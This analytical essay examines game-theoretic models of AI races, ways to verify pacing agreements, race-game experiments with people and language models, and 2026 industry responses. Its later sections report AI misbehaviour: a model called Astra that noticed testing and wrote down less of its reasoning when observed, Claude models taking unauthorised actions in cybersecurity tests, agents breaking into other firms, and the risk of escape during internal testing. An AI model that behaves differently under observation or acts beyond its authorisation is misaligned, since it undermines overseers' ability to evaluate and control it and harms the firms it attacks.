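At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer the race because it makes their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − δ) = 0.5, which outweighs the risk. Each firm can also secure at least the 0.43 on its own, because a rival cannot overtake a firm that goes at full speed or make the race more dangerous. Pacing therefore cannot last, and the game is a deadlock in the terms used for the earlier games.

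The upper cutoff depends on what a leader would do if its rival were certain to race. A leader that slows to the speed of safety research gives up growth at a rate of (1 − g)α = 1 but escapes the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. At a hazard of 1.2, a leader far ahead of its rival gets about 0.33 from pacing alone and 0.31 from racing. The racing plan therefore fails, because any firm that found itself ahead would abandon it. The result covers only these two plans, so there may be other equilibria in which firms run some risk.

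Between the cutoffs, the firms need to trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which one firm is level with safety research and the other is slightly behind. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up, and the rival then paces too, the leader gets a payoff of 0.370. If the rival keeps racing instead, and the leader has to start racing again, the leader gets 0.340. If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.345. The leader should therefore slow down if it is more than about 17 percent sure that its rival will join it.

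Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that races gains less ground on one that paces. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.3 then allows pacing, and a hazard of 0.8 rules out racing. If g falls to 0.1, the cutoffs rise to 0.9 and 1.8, and firms will race at a hazard of 0.8. But if the hazard starts at zero and grows slowly with the distance, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research is almost as fast as development.

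Patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to later dangers. If the hazard is constant, patience makes no difference.

Even firms that follow the pacing plan will race if safety research is too far behind, because during the long wait for it they would lose growth and still be in danger from the AI they already had. In the example, with a hazard of 0.8 and again a discount rate of 10 percent a year, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety research needs less than about three years to catch up. If it needs longer, they give up on it and race. A slowdown that would have been stable early on may therefore be unstable later.

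As in the RAND model, firms could also threaten to race forever if either speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing. Cooperation can still involve risk, because firms that are patient enough can sometimes do better than pacing by taking turns to develop riskily.

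### When the catastrophe deters

The three models make different assumptions about what a developer can do and how its rival responds.

| | Preemption | *Racing to Ruin* | *Cooperating against Catastrophe* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice** | Deploy first or let the rival do so | When to stop for good | How fast to develop, at every moment |
| **Rival's response to restraint** | Deploys anyway | Sees it and can stop | Sees it and can slow down or speed up |
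| **Source of the danger** | Deploying AGI | Developing the most advanced AI | Getting ahead of safety research |
| **Effect of greater danger** | Larger suicide region | Earlier stop | Pacing more likely |
| **Prediction** | Deployment too early | Race ends between floor and ceiling | Racing, either or pacing, depending on the hazard |

The contradiction comes from the row on the rival's response. In the suicide region, by definition, V is too low for a developer without a rival to want to deploy. Suppose again that V is 100 and D is 900, and that A permanently and visibly gives up. B would get −110 from deploying and 0 from not deploying, so it stops too. If A foresees this, it expects 0 from stopping instead of −180, compares that with −110 from deploying, and counts D in full. This reasoning applies the backward induction from *Racing to Ruin* to Tan's payoffs, and it ends the race throughout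 the suicide region.

Tan accepts part of this argument. He writes that if reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, the leader could ignore the competition and wait for the survival threshold. He expects this restraint to end when the rivals get close to deployment, because a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe AGI of its own.

Most rivals are neither certain to deploy nor certain to stop. Let z be the probability A assigns to B deploying if A holds back. Holding back is then worth −180z to A, and deploying is still worth −110, so A should hold back if z is below about 61 percent. If D is 9,000, A should hold back if z is below about 96 percent. The worse the catastrophe, the less likely B's restraint needs to be for A to hold back. D cancels out of the comparison only if z is exactly 1.

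The size of the catastrophe also matters in *Racing to Ruin*, although Fudenberg and Koh do not vary it. In their model, firms lose only their future profits in a catastrophe. If each firm lost ten times as much, development would be worth the risk only while profits grew ten times as fast as the hazard. In the market-share example, profits would have to grow at a rate of 2 at the start, but they grow at 0.8, so neither firm would begin development.

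How likely B is to stop depends partly on whether A's stop is final. In Tan's model, a developer that holds back could still deploy a moment later, so its rival has as much to fear as before. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops is no longer a threat. A real developer that announces a halt keeps its models, chips and staff, at least for a while, so its rival may reasonably treat the halt as a pause. To get the response Fudenberg and Koh describe, the developer would have to give up something it could not quickly get back. But in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a slowdown can hold even though firms can speed up at any time, because each knows its rival would notice and could race too.

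The outcome also depends on whether B would want to stop if it were alone. If B thinks the risk is low, or cares much more about winning the prize than about avoiding the catastrophe, it will continue whatever A does. However worried A is, it then faces the choice Tan describes. The cancellation argument fits a cautious developer with a reckless rival better than two equally worried developers, because each developer's fear partly protects the other. Fudenberg and Koh use this in one of their proofs. A firm that pauses can count on some restraint from its rival, because a disaster would end the rival's profits too.

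The size of a catastrophe can matter even against a rival that is certain to race, if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state therefore pauses whatever its rival does once the possible harm is great enough. A state that pauses might still win safely, whereas Tan's follower has no such chance.

The models also differ on how rivals would react to news that AI is more dangerous than they thought. In Tan's model, they would carry on as before, or speed up if each considered itself the safer one. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, they would stop earlier or become more willing to slow down. If both sides took the news seriously, each should also become more confident that the other would respond to a halt, which would lower z. But if only one side believed the news, that side would become more afraid without gaining a reason to expect its rival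 to stop.

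## Slow detection and doubt about the rival

The chance that a rival stops depends on whether it notices that the other firm has stopped and whether it would respond. Fudenberg and Koh examine these conditions separately in *Racing to Ruin*.

### A stop that the rival has not noticed

Suppose two firms are at the ceiling of the race, and each would stop if it saw the other stop. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The hazard λ is constant and higher than α, so development isn't worth the risk once the rival has stopped. When a firm stops, its rival finds out after a random delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the *detection rate*.

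If both firms race forever, their profits grow at rate α − β, while discounting at rate r and the hazard reduce the value of future profits. Per unit of current profit, racing is worth

1 / (r + λ − α + β).

A firm that stops first is exposed until its rival notices. Its technology stands still, its profits shrink at rate β and the danger continues. Once the rival notices, it stops too, and the first firm keeps whatever profits it has left, which are worth 1/r per unit. Stopping first is therefore worth

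(1 + ω/r) / (r + λ + β + ω).

The two values are equal when

ω = rα / (λ − α + β).

Below this detection rate, racing forever is an equilibrium because neither firm gains by stopping first. Above it, the race eventually stops in every equilibrium of this example.

Suppose r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. The threshold is then 0.05/0.75 = 1/15. If these are rates per year, endless racing is an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped.

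That standard is very easy to meet, especially as a hazard of 1 implies a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year. At the threshold, the rival has only a one in 16 chance of noticing before a disaster. Even that chance is worth taking, because a safe joint stop is worth 10 and racing only 1.18.

The threshold rises with α and with impatience, and falls as the technology gets more dangerous. It cannot exceed rα/β, because λ is higher than α. If a rival's progress harms a firm half as much as the firm's own progress benefits it, and the discount rate is 10 percent, an average detection delay of less than five years rules out an endless race. Even with slower detection, a joint stop is an equilibrium. Slow detection alone therefore does little to explain why firms that know each other's aims would race forever.

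### Holding out for the rival to stop first

Above the threshold, each firm wants the race to end but would rather stop second, because it can then advance while its rival stands still. Economists call this a *war of attrition*. The table uses the same numbers, and its last column shows what each firm loses if both race for one more average delay before stopping together.

| Average delay | Stopping first | Stopping on learning that the rival has | Gain from being second | Loss if both race on |
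|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 years** | 3.24 | 5.45 | 2.21 | 7.21 |
| **6 months** | 6.27 | 8.08 | 1.81 | 3.05 |
| **1 month** | 9.06 | 9.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Faster detection gives the second firm less time to pull ahead, so a firm gains less from holding out. But each further week of joint racing is as harmful as before. A firm will therefore hold out only if its rival is likely to give way soon, and the expected time the firms spend beyond the ceiling shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

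A short overshoot can still be dangerous. If the hazard rate is 1 per year, an extra month of racing carries an 8 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh prove an upper limit on the expected overshoot in every equilibrium, but it is loose. With these numbers, it applies only if the average delay is under about three weeks, and at an average delay of one week the limit is about five months.

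### A rival that might never stop

Suppose each firm suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", but it need not be irrational. In the example, profits grow at 0.5, so a firm that put the hazard at 0.4 would continue whatever its rival did. Disagreement about the risk can therefore be enough to create this doubt.

Two firms can agree to stop on the same date, each without seeing whether the other has kept its word, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. The table shows the value of each choice if detection takes two years on average, a rate of 0.5 per year.

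| Choice | Rival is willing to stop | Rival never stops |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop on the agreed date** | 10 | 0.74 |
| **Race on until the rival's stop is confirmed** | 5.45 | 1.18 |
| **Stop first, with no agreed date** | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| **Race forever, with no agreed date** | 1.18 | 1.18 |

Let ℓ be the odds that the rival is willing to stop, meaning the probability that it is divided by the probability that it isn't. Keeping to the agreed date beats waiting for confirmation if 10ℓ + 0.74 is more than 5.45ℓ + 1.18, so ℓ has to be above about 0.10. Stopping first beats racing forever if 3.24ℓ + 0.74 is more than 1.18ℓ + 1.18, which requires odds above about 0.21. As probabilities, the boundaries are 9 and 17 percent, and they separate three zones:

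- **Low trust.** Every equilibrium is a race that continues until disaster, even if both firms are in fact willing to stop.
- **Medium trust.** The firms can stop together on an agreed date. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, because neither would go first.
- **High trust.** Stopping first pays if the rival would otherwise keep racing. Two willing firms might still race forever, but with a probability of at most (0.21/ℓ)². If each is 50 percent sure of the other, that is about 4 percent.

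The boundaries are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as the race. The example's discount rate also breaks the paper's condition that r be above α − β, although the formulas used here don't need that condition. A rate of 0.3 meets the condition and raises the boundaries to 19 and 47 percent.

Doubt about the rival hinders a stop more than slow detection does. If the firms have no doubt about each other, they can always stop together, however slow detection is, but when doubt is high enough, no equilibrium includes a stop.

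### When faster detection backfires

Better monitoring makes it easier for a firm to stop first, because that firm benefits if its rival finds out quickly. But it makes it harder for firms to stop together on an agreed date. Quick detection tempts each firm to race on briefly and stop only after checking that the other has stopped, and if both do this, neither stops. The table shows how sure a firm must be that its rival is willing to stop.

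| Average delay | To stop together | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| **4 years** | 7% | 30% |
| **2 years** | 9% | 17% |
| **1 year** | 12% | 11% |
| **6 months** | 18% | 8% |
| **1 month** | 52% | 5% |

Suppose the odds are 0.09, a probability of about 8 percent. The firms can stop together as long as detection takes more than about 28 months on average. If detection is faster, that agreement fails, and stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the average delay falls below about seven months. Between those two delays, every equilibrium is an endless race, so cutting the delay from three years to one would make matters worse.

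However fast detection is, a firm needs at least about 5 percent confidence in its rival before it will stop first. If firms trust each other less than that, they need evidence about each other's intentions as well as faster monitoring. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification could mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would then grow as states saw each other comply. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, though, firms below the 5 percent level never stop, so they have no compliance to observe.

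### Progress that stays inside the company

In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops wants its rival to know, but the rival finds out only after a delay. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can cheat on a slower pace without being noticed at first, because its rival sees a new capability only later, when the firm deploys it.

Whether pacing survives depends on the same two cutoffs as before. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is. If the effective hazard is at or above the lower cutoff but the actual hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a critical lag, at which cheating and pacing are equally profitable. If the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag, because the danger deters a firm from racing even if its rival would never react. Joint racing is an equilibrium at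 every lag.

In the earlier pacing example, safety research runs at half of full speed and the discount rate is 10 percent a year. The critical lag is then about 2.6 years if the hazard is 2 percent a year. If the hazard is 2.7 percent, the critical lag is more than ten years, so a few months of secrecy would hardly matter. But in that example a firm's own progress raises its profits by less than 7 percent a year, which seems slow for AI.

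Suppose instead that a firm's progress raises its profits at a rate of 105 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them at 100 percent, so that profits depend mostly on who is ahead. The critical lag is then about seven weeks at a hazard of 3 percent a year, seven months at 5 percent and 18 months at 10 percent. Embedded evaluators, who could shorten the lag, are therefore most useful where being ahead matters most and the danger is only moderate.

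The model assumes that a new capability earns profits and creates danger only once the firm deploys it. But AI companies can use a system for their own research before release, and the system can escape during internal testing. Using the system before release would make secrecy more profitable, but the danger during testing would make secrecy less attractive.

### What outsiders can verify

Both models reduce monitoring to a single delay. In practice, the delay depends on what a rival has to hide, and some activities may never be detected.

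Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check that declared uses of AI chips are what their owner claims, and that nobody is making undeclared use of chips, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The paper covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and it describes six largely independent ways to check them:

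- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

The last three need little new technology and could provide some assurance fairly soon, but how well they would work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. States could probably get around the first three until researchers have made much more progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also predicts that any agreement in the near future will depend on low-tech methods.

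Detection could be very fast at a known site. Training a large model typically alternates between computation and communication about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick up this rhythm. In their simulations, it caught at least 87 percent of training runs within a day, even when the operator used the best disguise the researchers found. A day is far shorter than any of the delays that caused trouble in the examples above. But the method has not yet been tested on measurements from a real data centre with many chips, and other computing work with a similar rhythm can set off false alarms.

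Inspectors also can't meter a data centre they don't know exists. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, identifies hidden computing capacity as the problem most likely to become unmanageable. As algorithms improve, dangerous systems will need less computing power, so an agreement will have to cover smaller projects. Better chips will let those projects fit into smaller buildings, and training methods that need less communication between sites will let them spread across several. Small facilities are already hard to find with current methods.

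Models kept for internal use raise a similar difficulty. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines secure devices that could prove how a data centre's chips had been used. States could then check that every publicly available model came from a reported training run. This check would not reveal a model that a company trained elsewhere and kept to itself. The paper acknowledges that a race between governments could continue in secret.

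Research can also advance without a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms for checking limits on such research. They cover covert projects, high-risk organisations, the use of declared chips and the general spread of AI know-how. The paper ranks them by an informal judgment of their costs and benefits, which suggests what might be worth developing but doesn't measure how quickly anyone would catch a violation.

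In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, hidden capacity creates a problem more like doubt than delay. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that news of a rival stopping is always true. But a real rival could shut down every declared training run, show nothing on any meter, and continue elsewhere. Faster meters would not help another developer tell whether the rival had really stopped. Intelligence work and whistleblowers might help, even if they took months.

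### How much time a discovery leaves

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one six months behind the other. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it gets most of its early progress from the leader's discoveries and has less to learn from them as it closes the gap.

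During a joint pause, the capability gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example. A country that secretly resumed development would therefore advance faster the longer the pause had lasted. After a two-year pause, the follower could catch up in less than six months.

The less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it needs to deter cheating. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive once the follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If both countries do verified safety research during the pause, the agreement can last 25.5 months.

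These figures rest on assumed payoffs and an illustrative forecast, so the dates mean little. The mechanism is more credible, and it is a problem for long pauses such as the five-year one proposed in Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project. The response time shrinks as computing power grows, so a limit on new chips would make it shrink more slowly. Closely matched countries have less time to begin with. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

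### The price of being watched

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but monitoring can also expose a state to attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this risk to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons, even though arms races are wasteful. As Katzke and Futerman summarise the argument, inspectors need to see enough to be sure a state is complying, but if they see too much, they learn things that threaten its security. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance would also reveal too much, so the states prefer to keep arming.

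In the earlier bargaining example, an agreement saved 20 from a prize worth 100. If inspections exposed secrets worth 12 to each side, the two sides would lose 24 in total, more than the agreement saved, and both would do better to race. This could happen even if the inspections caught every violation immediately.

The trade-off is worst under two conditions, which Katzke and Futerman take from work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that access reveals more when the technology is part of everything a state does. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but they are hopeful about an agreement limited to superintelligence. A superintelligence project would currently need enormous data centres, which are visible from outside and unlike most civilian AI work,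 and no economy would depend on a system that nobody had built yet.

The second point is weaker if the same data centres also serve customers and armed forces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites and other kinds of data centre, so that inspectors would see less of what they don't need to see. An outside power meter also limits what inspectors see, because it can indicate training without giving anyone access to a model or its data. Methods that would reveal more about what chips are doing, such as intercepting their data, need stronger protection against theft. It is harder to limit what searches for hidden sites reveal, since a state could not open every suspicious building without also exposing legitimate secrets.

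### Several rivals, an unknown hazard and reversible stops

Fudenberg and Koh's two papers model two firms with identical payoffs. With more firms, the danger can persist if even one refuses to stop. To stop first when the average delay was one month, a firm in the first example had to be only 5 percent sure that its rival was also willing to stop. If it had five rivals that all had to be willing, and the payoffs were otherwise the same, it would have to be about 55 percent sure of each, assuming their intentions were independent.

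A leading firm with a lot to lose from openness may resist monitoring that a lagging firm would welcome, since the lagging firm could learn from what it saw. A country with little computing power may also find it harder to respond to a violation than a country with a lot.

The firms in both papers know the hazard exactly. If they didn't, a rival that continued after the other firm stopped might be reckless, have evidence that the risk was lower, or not have noticed the stop yet. Each case calls for a different response. The firm that stopped would need to give evidence about the risk to a rival that thought the danger was lower, but would only need to tell an unaware rival that it had stopped.

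*Racing to Ruin* treats a stop as permanent, so a rival has to confirm it only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can speed up again. Confirming that a company was idle in March would then give little assurance about April, so monitoring would have to last as long as the agreement.

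## What experiments and the conduct of developers and governments show

The models differ on how developers respond to danger and to each other. Nobody can rerun the AI race to find out, but researchers can put people into a much smaller one. In July 2026 Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. Each played one race against one other person, both acting as companies competing for "technological supremacy".

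### A race game played for money

In each round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved a player forward one and a half. Each got 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 points if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so neither player knew which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

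Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

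The rules imply these average payoffs, in points, for a race of nine rounds, the expected length:

| Choices | Maximum 10% | Maximum 60% | Maximum 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always choose Safe** | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| **Both always choose Unsafe** | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| **One Unsafe choice against a rival that always chooses Safe** | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| **Safe once, then always Unsafe, against a rival that always chooses Unsafe** | 17 | 17 | 17 |

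At a maximum risk of 10 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe, so there is hardly any dilemma. At 60 percent they do much worse, but each still gets more by matching the other (27) than by falling behind (17). At 90 percent, a player whose rival always chooses Unsafe would rather lose than match the rival. The temptation to cheat a little is strong at every level, because a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always chooses Safe and adds only a 10 percent risk even when the maximum is 90 percent.

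Fernández Domingos and Han compared four strategies: always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, and copying the rival's last choice after starting with either Safe or Unsafe. When the maximum is 10 or 60 percent, players in equilibrium choose Unsafe throughout. When it is 90 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to start with Safe and then copy each other, so both stay safe. The researchers also modelled a population in which the more profitable strategies spread. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives that model's main predictions as 99 percent Unsafe choices at the lowest maximum, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest.

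People behaved quite differently, choosing Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and 56 percent of the time at both 60 and 90 percent. The researchers had preregistered the comparison between 60 and 90 percent, which showed no effect of the greater danger. The drop from 64 to 56 percent may be real, but the researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members came from a different mix of countries. South Africans made up 69 percent of that group, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

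The experiment shows that people can race without misjudging the danger or their rival's progress. Players knew how to calculate the risk, and they saw each other's position and past choices after every round. When the maximum risk was 90 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. A taste for risk doesn't explain the racing, since people who had picked riskier gambles in an earlier task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. Confusion might explain some of it, because although players had to pass a comprehension test, each ran only one race and could not learn from an earlier one.

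Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not registered in advance. The strongest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had. Among players who had last chosen Safe, the odds of switching were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. But two reckless players would also produce this pattern without reacting to each other. In the regression they had registered, which allows each pair its own average, the odds rise by only about a third, and the effect narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

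The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is even weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the player who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was, if anything, associated with slightly more Unsafe choices.

### What a private setback leaves out

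The experiment differs crucially from the threshold model because a player who falls behind is at no risk, whereas a developer that stays out of the race in the model is still in danger from its rival's AI.

Suppose that a setback wiped out both players' earnings instead. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who stayed half a step behind a rival that always chose Unsafe would expect 1.7 points instead of 17. Matching the rival would still be worth about 7 points if a single draw decided the outcome for both, so keeping up would now be the better choice. If each player's development could separately ruin both, matching the rival would be worth only 0.7 points, and falling behind would be better again. The same effect appears in the threshold model, where a second builder that added enough danger did better to stay out.

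Selfish players would therefore often have more reason to race under a shared danger than they had in the experiment. But people may also be more careful when someone else would suffer, and the experiment cannot show which effect is stronger because a setback affected only the player who took the risk. A game with a £2 prize also cannot show how people would treat a risk of death. Players could not stop, because even Safe development moved them forward, and they could not talk or sign an agreement. The game is closer to the RAND model, in which two countries choose a pace, than to a choice about whether to build superintelligence.

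The results apply best to smaller dangers that fall mostly on the company responsible, such as lawsuits and lost customers after its AI agents break into another firm. Companies faced such dangers in 2026.

### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues reported an experiment in which seven language models played the same two-player game. The table shows how often each population chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

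| Population | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 17% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | 33% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 54% |
| **People** | 56% |
| **Three Gemini models** | 73–83% |

People varied much more than the models did. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to sort the races into eleven typical patterns of play. All eleven appeared in people's races, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns, both of which began with Safe choices by both sides. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people, but about half of its races fit none of the patterns.

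A model can also make plausible choices without keeping track of the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22 percent of the time and the expected payoffs only 17 percent. When the researchers replaced Safe and Unsafe with code letters, the model's later choices depended on which letter stood for which action. So a low rate of Unsafe choices doesn't show that a model is cautious.

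Adding rivals did not consistently make the models more reckless. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading. When its instructions described an executive who liked risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). These results come from particular models and prompts, and are very weak evidence of how a company's managers would act.

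### What to expect from real developers

Real companies' conduct is harder to interpret than experimental results because nobody assigns the companies' payoffs. But the explanations for racing make different predictions about how a company will respond to a rival's offer to slow down and how it will view rules that would bind everyone.

| Explanation | Response to the offer | View of binding rules |
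|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Keeps racing, even if the offer is sincere | Welcomes them |
| **Stag hunt** | Slows down if confident that the rival will | Welcomes them, though good monitoring might be enough |
| **Deadlock** | Declines | Opposes them |
| **Strong optimism about control** | Declines until bad news changes its mind | Opposes them until then |
| **Doubt about the rival** | Asks for proof | Wants checks on others, but protects its own secrets |
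| **Commitment problem** | Asks what would stop the rival from breaking the deal later | Welcomes them if someone can enforce them |

An offer to slow down if others do is weak evidence, since almost any developer can make one without giving anything up. Slowing down alone does require giving something up, and a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would never do it.

### Calls for an option to slow down

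OpenAI had already made some of its restraint conditional. Its 2025 safety framework allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). This policy resembles the copying strategies in the experiment. Through it, OpenAI warns rivals that recklessness will spread, but also tells them that it may not stay careful if others don't.

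In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" development of the most advanced AI. Verdict's *Anthropic urges pause in frontier AI development over oversight* presents this as an appeal for a pause, but in the words it quotes, Favaro and Clark ask only for the option. Anthropic also warned that a pause might be ineffective unless countries such as China took part, and that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Both problems concern trust between rivals and could arise even if everyone were right about the danger.

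An open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* followed in July. More than 1,300 employees from every leading US AI company signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support from their official accounts, and Sam Altman said the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development."

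Companies that preferred racing to any slowdown would have had little reason to endorse a letter supporting research into ways to slow AI development, so the letter is some evidence against deadlock. It doesn't help distinguish between the other explanations, because supporting the research doesn't commit a company to slowing down, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma would want the ability to slow down as much as one in a stag hunt.

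### Pauses after incidents

That summer both companies slowed some of their work. Rodriguez says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Anthropic paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

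These pauses may be consistent with the prisoner's dilemma, even though neither company waited for a binding agreement. An AI that breaks into other firms' computers harms its own developer as well as warning of a shared catastrophe, so a company that cared only about its own profits might stop for a few weeks to avoid another break-in. Anthropic tied the teams' return to its own security criteria, as one would expect if it was mainly repairing its own systems. The two companies also had trouble in the same summer, so each fell less far behind the other than it would have by pausing alone.

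The pauses do show that the companies responded to bad news, as rational optimists should. OpenAI's next decision is harder to interpret. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI may have thought that the risk was low despite the inconclusive tests, or that waiting would only help its rivals. Rodriguez favours the second explanation, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.

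Tan's model of preemption implied that a warning shot would not slow the race unless it led to penalties or to sharing the prize. Two leading companies slowed down over the summer without either, which partly contradicts the model. But a delay of a few weeks may not change when anyone builds a superintelligence, and Axios noted that neither company was stopping. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. He added that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

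### Amodei's offer and the replies

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei wrote that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so developers would not have known what to do with the time. He now thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

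He therefore changed his mind both because he saw more danger and because, in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, he thought safety research could now advance faster, which makes pacing easier to sustain. His argument also implies that a company could have resisted a pause in 2023 without being reckless, if it thought the pause would only postpone the same risk.

Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
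2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let others check its conduct but would not require it to slow down. The limits on speed depended on other companies and governments. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Wanting to slow down without losing ground is equally consistent with a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

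Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to let evaluators into OpenAI on similar terms, but this promise did not cover the pace of development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

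Musk's version could prevent some misuse, but models could still escape during development. It would also widen the gap between what a company has built and what its rivals can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a wider gap makes cheating more tempting.

Embedded evaluators are meant to close that gap, but early experience with them suggests that secrecy is an obstacle. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies let evaluators in but did not give them everything an employee could see, because they had intellectual property to protect and access was expensive and annoying to arrange. Coe and Vaynman's account of arms control predicts this difficulty, which can arise even when a company has no misconduct to hide.

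### What governments did

Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown. The Indian Express' *Let AI safety catch up* reports that he dismissed the risks as something that "won't happen" and said the United States must keep its lead over China. If he believes this, that would be enough to explain his policy, but he might also say it to keep investors confident or to avoid looking weak in front of a rival.

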